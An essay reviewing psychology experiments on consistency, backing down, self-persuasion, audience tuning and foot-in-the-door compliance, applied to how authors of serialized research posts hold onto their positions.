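In 1984, Daniel Stults, Lawrence Messé and Norbert Kerr suggested that the machine did more than discourage lying: it also gave participants something else to blame for their discomfort. People who blame the electrodes for their unease don't need to change their attitude to relieve it, so dissonance theory would also predict no change. When Stults and his colleagues let participants get used to the apparatus first, attitude change reappeared, even though participants still had reason to think the machine would expose a lie. This is a serious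 problem for the view that the original change was a pretence.

Also in 1984, Roy Baumeister and Dianne Tice varied whether people felt free to refuse and whether anyone could identify them with what they wrote. Later summaries of the experiment report that people who felt free to refuse changed their attitudes even when they were anonymous, but changed them more when they could be identified. An audience therefore seems to have increased the effect without being necessary for it.

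In 1996, Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues had people drink something unpleasant, write that they had liked it, and throw the paper away. Those who had been free to choose what to write later rated the drink more favourably than those who had not. As with the unsigned sheets in the line experiment, participants had very little reputation to protect. But the result relies on a difference between free and forced statements, which the much larger replication with essays did not find. The evidence that people change their attitudes in private is therefore less secure than it looked in 1996.

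Each side came to accept part of the other's explanation. Tedeschi and Paul Rosenfeld accepted in 1981 that participants feel real distress, though they described it as embarrassment in front of others. Schlenker and colleagues defined self-presentation broadly enough to include unconscious efforts and imaginary audiences. Most dissonance researchers accepted that people sometimes shade their answers to impress the experimenter. Philip Tetlock and Antony Manstead argued in 1985 that both kinds of explanation had become so flexible that no single experiment could decide between them. For instance, if an imaginary audience counts, attitude change in an empty room is not evidence against impression management. The theory is easier to test if the audience is limited to real people who can trace a statement to its author.

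### When hiding a change of mind pays

Falk and Zimmermann built this narrower version into a model. Each person publicly chooses Red or Blue and later chooses again. Able people know the right answer for certain, while unsure people only receive a clue before each choice. The right answer stays the same, and observers see the choices but not the clues. Able people never have a reason to switch, so observers conclude that anyone who switches is unsure.

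A person gains 1 from choosing correctly and loses β times the probability that observers give to their being unsure. Let α be the share of able people. Let l be the probability that an unsure person still gives to their first choice after receiving a clue against it. If everybody repeats their first choice, repetition tells observers nothing, and they continue to think that each person is unsure with probability 1 − α. The two options are then worth:

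repeat: l − β(1 − α)

switch: (1 − l) − β

Repeating is at least as good as switching when

αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

The left side is the reputation that the person saves by repeating, and the right side is the accuracy that they give up.

Suppose the first clue is right 60% of the time and points to Red, while the second is right 80% of the time and points to Blue. The odds of Red are 1.5 after the first clue. The second clue is four times likelier if the answer is Blue, so it lowers the odds to 0.375, which makes l, the probability that Red is right, 27%. Switching to Blue would raise the chance of being right from 27% to 73%, a gain of about 0.45. If 40% of people are able, repeating Red is still the better choice once β reaches 0.45/0.4, or about 1.14. The person therefore hides the change of mind if being exposed as unsure is at least 1.14 times as bad as being right is good.

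This person updated perfectly, giving the second clue its full weight, and only their public answer is wrong. The clue is exactly as strong as the objection in our opening example. Staying silent about the change avoids the penalty for switching, but it doesn't make anyone look clever, because observers know that unsure people also repeat their answers.

If reputation matters little, unsure people follow their evidence, but this requires a lower β than the threshold of 1.14 suggests. An unsure person's two clues agree 56% of the time. If unsure people switch whenever their clues disagree, those who repeat are the 40% of the population who are able, plus 56% of the other 60%. Observers should therefore think that somebody who repeats has a 54% chance of being able, compared with 40% when everybody repeats. Repeating thus earns more admiration when people usually admit their mistakes, which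 makes hiding a mistake somewhat more tempting. As a result, unsure people keep following their evidence only if β is below about 0.84.

The next table shows how large β must be before staying silent is worthwhile when everyone else also repeats their first choice. The first clue is right 60% of the time in every case.

| Accuracy of the contrary clue | Belief left in the first choice | 10% able | 40% able | 80% able |
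|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 27% | 4.55 | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| 95% | 7% | 8.54 | 2.13 | 1.07 |

The stronger the evidence, the more accuracy a person gives up by staying silent, but that loss can't exceed 1. If 40% of people are able and β is above 2.5, no evidence will produce a public change of mind. The share of able people matters just as much, because switching hurts a person's reputation more when most people supposedly know the answer. When hardly anybody knows it, observers already assume that the person didn't. Admitting a mistake should therefore hurt a researcher's reputation less in a new field, unless the researcher is known as one of the few who understand it.

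The model also depends on the right answer staying the same. If it can change, able people will switch when it does, and observers can no longer treat a switch as a sign of being unsure. Falk and Zimmermann point out that repeating an old answer in a changed situation can look rigid or even stupid. They think this explains why politicians try so hard to convince people that circumstances have changed. An author has the same incentive to credit a reversal to a new result, even if the real cause was an error already visible in the first post.

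Falk and Zimmermann also allow the observer to be the person making the choice. People may remember what they did better than the information they had at the time, and judge their own ability by whether they were consistent. The equations stay the same, but keeping a choice private no longer reduces the pressure to be consistent. This version is closer to the internal desire for consistency that they favoured in their 2018 paper.

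### Counting letters

Falk and Zimmermann tested the model by having students estimate how often the letter "e" appeared in a text of 1,966 letters. The students saw one text for a minute and gave an estimate, then did the same with another. Both texts contained 233 e's, and the students knew that the two counts were equal. Each estimate paid up to €5, with 10 cents deducted for every percentage point of error.

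In the control group, 72 students did only this. Another 64 students knew that an evaluator would later choose one student from a pair to make a third estimate and receive a €10 prize. The 32 evaluators earned more if the student they chose was accurate. They learned only how far apart each candidate's two estimates had been.

Three quarters of the evaluators chose the candidate with the smaller gap. A candidate whose estimates were within 5 of each other had about a 70% chance of selection, while one whose estimates were more than 31 apart had about a 22% chance. The students evidently expected this:

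| | Control group | Students competing for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two estimates | 53.8 | 17.3 |
| Correlation between the two estimates | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Share with a gap below 15 | about 25% | about 70% |

In the control group, the evaluators' rule would have made sense, because students with smaller gaps tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.43 between gap and error). Among the competing students, the correlation was not significantly different from zero. When consistency won prizes, weak estimators could be as consistent as good ones. A reader who trusts an author because their estimates never change may be making the same mistake as the evaluators. The lack of a significant correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because gaps varied much less among the competing students, which alone would make any link with accuracy harder to detect.

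The experiment shows that people will act consistently when they can earn money by doing so, but not quite that an audience makes them consistent. The competing students had an evaluator and a chance to earn €10, while the control group had neither, and most of the effect may have come from the money. The students also gave up little by being consistent, because nobody received evidence against their first estimate. Both texts had the same number of e's, so the first estimate was useful information about the second text, and it made sense to move somewhat towards it. The letter experiment is better evidence than the pea experiment that people use consistency to impress others, but weaker evidence that consistency makes them less accurate.

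*Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017) is the journal version of the model and experiment. Its main conclusions are the same: consistency is associated with skill, others value it, and people therefore act consistently.

### How audiences judge people who back down

In the model, observers know that somebody switched but not why. Forum readers can usually see both the objection and the reply, so they can judge whether the author should have changed position. In experiments where observers see the evidence, they judge backing down much more favourably.

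The main source for this explanation is *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019), which begins with a real competition for start-up funding. Investors questioned 84 entrepreneurs after their pitches and sometimes presented facts that contradicted them. Twenty of the entrepreneurs backed down. The published numbers imply that 11 of these 20 reached the final (55%), compared with 11 of the other 64 (17%), so those who backed down were about three times as likely to advance. The paper describes them as 5.87 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio.

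Backing down may not have caused this, since entrepreneurs who listen well could also have better businesses, and some of the 64 may never have faced a contradictory fact. So John and colleagues ran an experiment in which 311 people recruited online read about an entrepreneur who had left labour costs out of his profit forecast. Half read that he corrected the forecast when a moderator pointed out the omission, and the other half read that he insisted the forecast was right.

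| Mean rating (1–7) | Corrected the forecast | Insisted it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Should advance | 4.95 | 3.45 |
| Intelligent | 5.13 | 3.97 |
| Confident | 4.50 | 5.65 |

Backing down made the entrepreneur look more intelligent but less confident, and intelligence mattered more in deciding who should advance. The weight given to each trait depends on the job. In another experiment, 73% of participants preferred a candidate who had backed down in a debate when choosing an engineer, but only 49% did when choosing a motivational speaker. A researcher is presumably judged more like an engineer when answering a technical objection, and perhaps more like a speaker when recruiting people to an agenda.

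The type of question matters even more. John and colleagues had 645 people judge someone who was asked whether capital punishment deters crime. When the question asked what the evidence showed, and the person then saw a contrary study, backing down raised ratings of their judgment from 3.81 to 4.72. When it asked for a personal opinion, and the person saw only that someone else disagreed, backing down lowered the ratings from 4.60 to 3.74. Similarly, in a 1974 study, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that people seemed more intelligent if they resisted persuasion on a matter of taste. Objections to research agendas fall between these cases. A failed experiment is evidence, but "I doubt this will scale" may look to readers like one person's opinion, and an author who gives way to it may look weak.

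Scientists seem to judge one another in the same way. In a 2015 study by Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg, published scientists read about a researcher whose finding had convincingly failed to replicate. They rated a researcher who admitted being wrong as more competent and trustworthy than one who refused to. This is the closest of these studies to our author's situation, although the researcher was hypothetical and the evidence unusually clear.

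If backing down makes a good impression, we might wonder why people avoid it. John and colleagues asked 198 people to imagine either changing or keeping a position after reading contrary evidence, and to predict how somebody else would rate them. The participants correctly expected to look more intelligent and less confident if they changed it, and the paper concludes that they understood the consequences. But a separate group of observers had rated people in the same scenario, and the sizes don't match:

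| Effect of backing down (points on a 7-point scale) | Predicted | Observers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | +0.65 | +1.36 |
| Perceived confidence | −1.10 | −0.93 |

People expected to lose more in apparent confidence than they would gain in apparent intelligence, but they actually gained more than they lost. The comparison is between different samples, so it only suggests that people may stay silent to protect their reputation from a penalty they overestimate.

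John and colleagues favor the explanation that people refuse to back down to save face. They told 816 participants that either one or 20 evaluators would see whether they changed their position and rate them for it. With one evaluator, 56.3% backed down, compared with 50.6% with 20. They call this a significant effect of relative privacy, but a difference of under six points between groups of about 400 could easily be due to chance (p is about .10). The significant coefficient appears to describe only one of the experiment's two payment schemes. The matching coefficient for the other scheme cancels it exactly, which implies that audience size made no difference there. Nobody in the experiment could revise unseen, so it also provides little evidence about full anonymity.

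Francesca Gino co-authored the paper. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 2)*, reported evidence of fraud in four other papers she co-authored. She has denied committing fraud. They said that, as far as they knew, none of her co-authors had helped collect the data in those studies. Many Co-Authors has gathered her collaborators' unvetted accounts of where the data in their joint papers came from. None of this is evidence against this paper's five studies, whose data are online, but it makes an independent replication more valuable than usual.

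### An author who can revise anonymously

Suppose the researcher with three published posts can also give a revised estimate in an anonymous survey, while the posts remain public under the researcher's name. The explanations then predict different estimates. The figures below come from the opening example, where 43% was the benchmark for somebody with nothing at stake.

| Explanation | Public estimate | Anonymous estimate |
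|---|---|---|
| Reputation with others | 60% | 43% |
| Wish to look consistent to oneself | 60% | 60% |
| Self-justification | 60% | 60% |
| Self-perception | 60% | 60% |

An anonymous figure near 43% would be strong evidence that the author had been managing how they looked to others. A figure near 60% would count against reputation but wouldn't distinguish between the other three explanations. The figure would most likely fall in between, as Baumeister and Tice's results suggest. If it were 50%, for example, the audience would account for 10 of the 17 points and everything else for the remaining seven.

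Such a survey would have to convince authors that they were anonymous, since many of Deutsch and Gerard's students didn't realise that the others couldn't identify their answers. This is harder in a small field, where an author's reasons may identify them even without their name. It would therefore be better to ask only for a number, and to choose at random which authors give it anonymously and which give it under their names.

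The author's private choices offer another test of whether reputation is the whole explanation. If it is, an author whose confidence has fallen to 43% should start hedging where readers can't see it, perhaps by spending fewer hours on the agenda or quietly applying for other work. An author who has justified the claim to themselves should carry on as before. Quiet hedging would point to a hidden change of mind, but carrying on as before would not prove that the author still believed the claim, because Greenwald found that committed people could change their beliefs without changing their behaviour.

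## How arguing for a position changes the arguer

Arguing for a claim can make an author too confident in it, even if they feel no discomfort and don't worry about what readers think. The author looks mainly for supporting reasons, all of which may be sound, remembers the ones they used, and later judges the claim by what they remember. This resembles self-perception, in which people infer their beliefs from what they have said, except that here the author infers them from the reasons they have collected.

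Suppose twelve reasons bear on a claim, six on each side, and each favours its side by a factor of 1.3. Someone who started at 50% and found all twelve should stay there. An author drafting a persuasive post finds five of the supporting reasons and two of the opposing ones. The three extra supporting reasons raise the odds to 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3, or 2.2, which is 69%. The author has weighed each reason correctly, but has treated the seven as a fair sample when the purpose of the post determined which ones they found. The error remains even if the author updates correctly on later evidence. If they then meet the serious objection from our opening example and correctly divide the odds by four, they will be about 35% confident when they should be 20% confident.

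### Thinking before and after taking a position

People seem more likely to search one-sidedly when they have already taken a position and expect to defend it. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) varied both whether people had taken a position and whether they were accountable, meaning they expected to justify their views to somebody else.

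They asked 325 people for their thoughts on affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Half wrote down their thoughts before rating the policies, and the other half rated them first. Some believed that nobody could trace their answers to them. Before rating anything, the rest already expected to justify their ratings in a taped conversation with another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views.

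Two coders scored the thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric would score 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing the innocent would score 3, and someone who explained when each consideration should outweigh the other would score 5.

| Who would hear the justification | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after |
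|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Somebody of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex way when they expected to talk to a stranger of unknown views and had not yet taken a position. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, because people seem to look for objections before anybody else can raise them. Expecting the same conversation made people's thoughts simpler if they had already given their ratings, as we would expect if they were bolstering. All the averages are low, and even the highest, 2.05, is only halfway between seeing one side and seeing two. But people within each group differed little, so the gap between 2.05 and 1.39 is about 1.1 standard deviations.

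Taking a position did not simplify people's thinking when nobody would hear about it. Tetlock and colleagues had expected some simplification even then, because people want to be consistent with themselves. However, participants who answered anonymously may still have gathered reasons for their own side after taking a position. Most participants were liberal, and the anonymous ones listed 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue after giving their ratings, compared with 1.75 before, while the number of conservative thoughts hardly changed. The paper doesn't test this comparison separately.

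The experiment supports only the first step of the mechanism, the one-sided search. Someone about to defend a rating has a practical reason to list points in its favour, just as a lawyer can take one-sided notes without believing the client. The researchers didn't ask for the ratings again or show anyone contrary evidence, so we don't know whether the bolstering made people more confident or harder to persuade.

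The ratings depended on the listener only among people who wrote their thoughts first. On a scale where 7 is the most liberal, their ratings averaged 5.49 when they expected a liberal listener and 4.37 when they expected a conservative one. Among people who gave their ratings immediately, the averages were 4.71 and 4.67. People apparently shifted towards the listener by thinking through the listener's point of view, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be automatic. Some of them may have been convinced, but Tetlock said in an interview with Beck (2017) that others make "elastic-band shifts", moving to where the audience is and snapping back when it leaves.

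### When accountability improves judgment

Tetlock's earlier experiments gave a more favourable picture of accountability. People who expected to justify their judgments relied less on what they first learned about a person, and were less overconfident when predicting what others would do. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the literature on when such benefits occur and concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached their judgment than about which judgment they reached.

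Even then, accountability helps only with mistakes that people would catch by paying closer attention. It can't help someone apply a statistical rule they never learned, and it can make judgment worse when the easiest answer to defend is a bad one.

A research forum meets some of these conditions. Many readers are well informed, and they usually say they care about accuracy. But someone who has published three posts has already taken a position, and probably knows from the comments what the regular readers think. The same readers could therefore improve the thinking behind a first post and encourage bolstering in the fourth. One possible remedy is to ask authors to account for their method instead of their conclusion.

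### Debaters on a randomly chosen side

To find out whether arguing for a position changes people's beliefs, researchers have to assign the positions, because people who choose their own mostly argue for what they already believe. Debating tournaments routinely assign positions. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments, two of them online. The organisers randomly assigned teams to support or oppose a motion, such as one regretting that the European Union had introduced freedom of movement. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and couldn't look anything up. They answered one survey just before the debate and another after it, about an hour later.

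Debaters estimated the probability that factual statements, each of which would help one side, were true. For the motion on free movement, one statement was that over 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated the probability that the side supporting the motion would win most of the other debates on it. Leaving out their own debate meant that confidence in their speaking ability shouldn't affect this estimate. More accurate answers to both questions gave them a better chance of winning a cash prize. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

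| Difference between supporters and opponents | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the supporters | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that supporters would win elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations (nine-step scale) | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

Every difference except the first one for donations was statistically significant. About half of the apparent rise in confidence is an artefact, because only the online debaters answered that question afterwards, and their gap was already 6.9 points at the start.

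These are gaps between opponents, so each side moved about half as far. The online judges, who knew the motions but had no side to argue, gave answers to the factual questions that fell roughly midway between the two. A debater therefore moved perhaps three or four points in 15 minutes. That is small, but the 7.2-point gap in factual beliefs was larger than the 4.6-point gap associated with the debaters' own political leanings. (Few of them were on the right, which probably kept the political gap small.)

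Neither reputation nor self-justification explains the first survey well. The debaters had not yet said anything in public, everyone knew that the sides were assigned at random, and an inaccurate answer could cost them money. In the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for some questions from €5 to €50, with no clear effect on either gap, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful reduction.

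An hour of hearing the other side did not clearly undo the effect. Online debaters had been listening, since they could list more opposing arguments after the debate than before it, 3.5 on average compared with 2.8. The gap in factual beliefs fell by about two points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of six to a rise of nearly two, so the debate may have removed much of the gap or none of it. When the online debaters answered factual questions again on the second day, the gap was still about 80% of its size after the debates, even though they had argued about other motions in the meantime.

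More experienced debaters showed a gap of about 4 points in factual beliefs, compared with 10 for the less experienced, but both groups showed a gap of about 6 points in confidence. Experience wasn't randomly assigned, so we can't say that practice reduced the bias. The judges, many of them accomplished debaters, predicted the bias and overestimated its effect on factual beliefs. Authors who know about the effect may still be subject to it.

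### Is the one-sided search responsible?

Before each debate, debaters had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the share of arguments favouring the debaters' own side accounted for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. The 14% figure is understandable, because a new argument against free movement gives little information about a percentage in an opinion survey. Both figures are rough, since the researchers did not randomly vary how many arguments the debaters found.

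A different explanation is that people persuade themselves because conviction makes them more persuasive. In *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), Schwardmann and van der Weele describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which people bet on their own results in an intellectual test. Those who knew they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well became more confident that they had, and this confidence made them more convincing. At the tournaments, debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their side scored slightly higher, but the evidence was weak (p just under .10).

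If the one-sided search is responsible, deliberately looking for opposing reasons should bring an author's confidence back down. If the wish to persuade is responsible, the author may find those reasons and still judge them too weak. The debaters fit the second explanation a little better, because they learned opposing arguments during the debate and their confidence in their side did not fall.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Averaged over all three measures, it was 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average in seven earlier laboratory and online experiments. The researchers suspect that journals favoured large effects, or that the earlier experiments used especially suitable topics. One of those experiments, by Linda Babcock and colleagues in 1995, varied whether people learned which side they were on before or after reading the file of an invented lawsuit. They then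 negotiated a settlement. Opponents disagreed more about what was fair, and about what a judge would award, if they had known their side before reading the file. A later replication found effects of 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations on these two measures, compared with 1.09 and 0.93 originally. So some of the bias apparently arises while people are reading the evidence, and people who learn their side only afterwards partly avoid it.

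Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, found a related result without having people argue. People gave their opinion on whether college education should be general or specialised, learned which view they would have to defend in an essay, and then judged the validity of arguments for both. Those who expected to defend the view they had rejected were comparatively open-minded about its arguments. Planning to write the opposing case may therefore help authors consider it more openly, but they usually argue for the side they already hold.

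### Adapting a message to its audience

Writers also adapt what they write to their readers, and this can change what the writers later remember. Tory Higgins and William Rholes reported this in 1978 and called it the saying-is-believing effect. In *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005), participants read a short essay about a person whose behaviour could look good or bad, for instance adventurous or reckless. They then described him to somebody who supposedly liked or disliked him. They wrote kinder descriptions for the listener who liked him, and later remembered the essay as closer to their description than it had been. The bias appeared even when they first tried to recall the essay two weeks later.

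The effect seems to occur only when people actually produce a message. Higgins and Rholes found no bias among people who expected to write a description but never did. Earlier research, though, had found that merely expecting a particular audience affected memory. In a 1958 study that Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe, people read arguments for and against lowering the voting age, supposedly to prepare a speech for a group on one side of the issue. A week later they remembered more of the points that favored that side. Perhaps people who expect to give a speech begin composing it as they read.

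Echterhoff and colleagues tested whether writing the message was enough. In their first experiment, 65 students in Cologne described a man called Michael to another student, Armin, who knew Michael and had to identify him from the description. The experimenter then told them whether Armin had succeeded. Coders rated how favourably the students recalled the original essay, from −5 to +5.

| Did Armin identify Michael? | Armin liked Michael | Armin disliked Michael |
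|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.84 | −0.63 |
| No | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Both groups had slanted their descriptions, but the bias appeared only in the group whose message seemed to have worked. In a second experiment, students showed the bias after writing for a member of their own group but not after writing for an outsider. Researchers now explain the effect by shared reality, the feeling of seeing something the same way as a person one trusts (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021). On this view, writers come to believe their slanted descriptions because the audience seems to confirm them.

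The bias in the first experiment may have shrunk rather than disappeared. With about 16 students in each cell, the 95% interval for the remaining difference is roughly −0.8 to 1.1, which includes a bias about two thirds as large as the one after success. The students might also have had good reason to consider Armin's opinion, because he knew Michael and they didn't. That would justify changing their impression of Michael, but not misremembering the essay.

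Other researchers have found the effect repeatedly, but three of the five replications that Echterhoff and colleagues list come from Higgins and his collaborators, so the evidence is less independent than it looks. Later studies have done more to add conditions than to test the original result on a large scale. In *Relational Motives Driving Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, only people writing for somebody they wanted to communicate with adapted their message, and they also showed the memory bias. Pinelli (2022) had people write for several audiences with different opinions, and their recall shifted only towards the audience with which they had established a shared reality. An author who addresses both supporters and critics of an agenda might therefore remember the evidence more as the supporters see it.

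### Posting under one's own name

According to secondary accounts of *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments* (2008), Amy Gonzales and Jeffrey Hancock asked students to present themselves as either extroverted or introverted, some on a public blog and others in a private text document. Afterwards, the bloggers rated their own personalities in line with the part they had played, but those who wrote privately did not.

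The one-sided search alone would not explain this difference, because students who wrote privately also had to recall times they had been outgoing or shy, and so should have shifted too. Perhaps an audience makes people think harder about what they write, or treat it as more binding. But the students were describing themselves, and most people can easily recall being both outgoing and shy. Playing a part should change a researcher's estimate of whether a technical claim holds less than it changed these self-descriptions, especially if there is relevant experimental evidence.

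In a 2011 follow-up, Joseph Walther and colleagues reported that feedback confirming the trait a person had performed strengthened the shift, much as Armin's success strengthened the memory bias. If the same applies to research posts, early praise could make an author more confident even when readers have added no evidence.

Little research examines how posting online changes the poster's opinions about anything other than themselves. Most studies of online sharing have examined its influence on readers, as *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* points out. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* compared online with face-to-face communication and found that the effect was not generally more likely in either. It was more likely online when the audience disliked the person described, and more likely face to face when the audience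 liked them. This reversal needs to be replicated before we can apply it to forums.

### Writing to persuade and writing to find out

Two researchers might both start out 50% confident in a claim, with one setting out to write the best case for it and the other to find out whether it is true, telling readers so without indicating which way they lean. The tournament results suggest that the first researcher's confidence will rise during drafting, before anyone reads the paper. We can't estimate the size of that rise by multiplying the debaters' three or four points, because weeks of work give an author time to find contrary evidence as well as many more supporting reasons. Debaters also know they got their side by chance, which should remind them to discount the arguments they found, while an author who chose the topic has no such reminder.

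The second researcher should read the evidence more evenly, as the people in Babcock's experiment did when they didn't yet know their side. Expecting to explain the result to well-informed readers should also help, if the researcher doesn't know what those readers want to hear. It's hard not to know this on a small forum, and Tetlock's participants shifted towards a listener's known views when they had time to think. The conclusions of an open inquiry may then drift towards the forum's usual opinion, which could look like consensus to someone who reads several such posts.

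The difference between the two researchers should also shrink once the second one publishes a firm conclusion, because both are then accountable for a stated position and will probably bolster it in their next posts. The second researcher can still return to any notes they kept on the opposing reasons, whereas the persuasive author may never have collected those reasons.

Persuasive writing is still useful, because somebody who searches hard for support can find reasons that a neutral reader would miss. If somebody else searches equally hard on the other side, readers get the best arguments for both. Courts and debating tournaments work this way, and they leave the verdict to people who haven't argued either case. But the author of a research series usually has to argue for a line of research and also decide whether to spend another year on it.

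## Small first steps and escalating commitment in serialized argument

Authors rarely commit to a research programme all at once. Someone who announces a two-year programme has often already written a post defining a term, another explaining why it matters, and a third that builds on both. Psychologists have studied two ways early steps like these could affect later ones. The foot-in-the-door effect is the tendency to grant a large request more readily after granting a small one. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action that one chose oneself.

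### Soap and road signs

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the foot-in-the-door effect in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), which describes two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a caller from a supposed consumers' group telephoned housewives. He asked some to answer a few questions about the soaps they used, and questioned those who agreed. He asked others the same favour, but told those who agreed that he was only lining people up for later. He only described the organisation to a third group. Three days later, all these women, and a fourth group the organisation had not contacted before, received a much larger request to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

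| First call | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, then the questions | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, but no questions | 33.3% |
| Description of the organisation only | 27.8% |
| None | 22% |

These percentages are consistent with groups of 36. At that size, the 31-point difference between the first and last groups has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 52 points, so the effect was probably real but could have been small.

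Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that only about two thirds of the women agreed to the first request. None of those who refused it accepted the visit, and the table includes them. Among the women who agreed to answer questions and then did so, nearly 80% must have accepted the visit. Comparing that figure with the 22% among women who received no first call would be misleading, because that group included some who would have refused any request, and Freedman and Fraser could not identify and remove them.

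The second experiment is more famous. The researchers asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, and the subject was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person, who appeared to have no connection with the first, asked for permission to put a large, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. It would have hidden most of the house. Dolinski gives the rates of agreement:

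| First request | About safe driving | About California's beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Display a small sign | 76.0% of 25 people | 47.6% of 21 |
| Sign a petition | 47.8% of 23 | 47.4% of 19 |

Only 16.7% of the 24 people who had received no earlier request agreed. The most surprising figure is the 47.4% in the bottom right corner, which is the share who agreed among residents who had heard from one person about a petition on the beauty of California and then from another about a sign on road safety. Neither loyalty to the person asking nor an interest in road safety aroused by the first request can explain this.

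However, this result is based on 9 of 19 people agreeing to the larger request, compared with 4 of 24. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 58 points, and the true interval is wider because the researchers assigned whole blocks to each condition and neighbours tend to resemble one another. Freedman and Fraser also did not report how many people agreed to the first request in this experiment, and they again counted everyone they had approached. The experiment is therefore evidence that receiving a small request makes people more compliant, but it doesn't establish that they have to agree to it first.

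### How large the effect is

Later research found much smaller effects. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) combined the existing experiments and estimated a correlation of .17 between receiving the small request and granting the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all people agree overall, this means about 58% agree after a small request and 42% without one. The original results correspond to correlations of about .32 for the soap survey and .59 for the two matching signs.

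Dillard and his colleagues found that the foot-in-the-door technique works only for causes that benefit others. Its effect depended on whether people were paid for the first request, but not on the delay between the two requests. In a 1979 experiment that Dolinski describes, Miron Zuckerman and colleagues telephoned people and asked them to spend five minutes discussing pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Two days later, someone else asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who were not offered money for the first request, 64.3% agreed, compared with 45% of a control group and 33.3% of those offered money.

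A good excuse may weaken the effect in the same way. In 1975, Seymour Uranowitz had a man ask women in supermarkets to watch his shopping while he looked for something he had lost. When he said he had lost a dollar bill, 80% of the women later alerted a stranger who had dropped a parcel. When he said he had lost his wallet, a much better reason to ask for help, 45% did so, compared with 35% of women who had not been asked for anything.

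These results suggest that people draw conclusions about themselves from a small favour only when nothing else explains why they did it. But Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, concluded from several meta-analyses that at least six processes can affect the outcome, including self-perception, a wish to be consistent, conformity and reactance (resistance to pressure). Some of these work against each other. For example, someone who has just done a favour may feel helpful or feel that they have done enough. This could explain why the average effect is small and results vary between experiments.

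Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013 (*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, 2020). In 2003, the foot-in-the-door technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it had no significant effect in either country, and people had also become less willing to agree. They add that no later study has found an effect as large as the original.

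The fall in compliance makes the 2013 result hard to interpret. Macmillan Learning doubts that any woman today would let several unknown men into her home because of a phone call, and if nearly everyone refuses, a small first request is unlikely to make much difference. The replication did not repeat the sign experiment, so the result for an unrelated subject still depends on those 19 residents.

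*Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) reports an experiment in which 1,008 people were invited by email to visit a humanitarian organisation's website. They were more likely to comply with a donation request if the site first asked them to sign a petition. An easy first step can also have the opposite effect. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts the foot-in-the-door prediction with slacktivism, in which people do something easy for a cause and then do less, and notes that studies have not consistently replicated the commitment effect. In 2014, Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza reported that people helped a cause less after a public token of support than after a private one, apparently because the public token had already made them look good. This finding counts against the view that publicity always increases commitment. An author who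 gets plenty of credit for a first post might similarly feel no need to write a second.

### What the first step changes

The usual explanation is self-perception, in which people infer from doing a small favour that they are the kind of person who helps. Donald Gorassini and James Olson tested this in 1995 by measuring how altruistic people considered themselves after granting a small request. According to Dolinski, the request made some people see themselves as more altruistic and made others more likely to agree to a second request. The people whose view of themselves had changed were no more compliant than the control group.

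Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, raised a simpler difficulty. He had 12 students keep a diary of every request they received, and another 12 report each one by text message. The diary group averaged 9.3 requests a day and granted 76%, while the text group averaged 11.8 and granted 62%. At that rate, a person would receive 130 to 165 other requests in the two weeks between the small sign and the large one. If each answer changed people's view of themselves, it's hard to see why one small sign would still matter. The samples were tiny and many of the requests were trivial, such as asking for the time, but earlier researchers had overlooked the problem.

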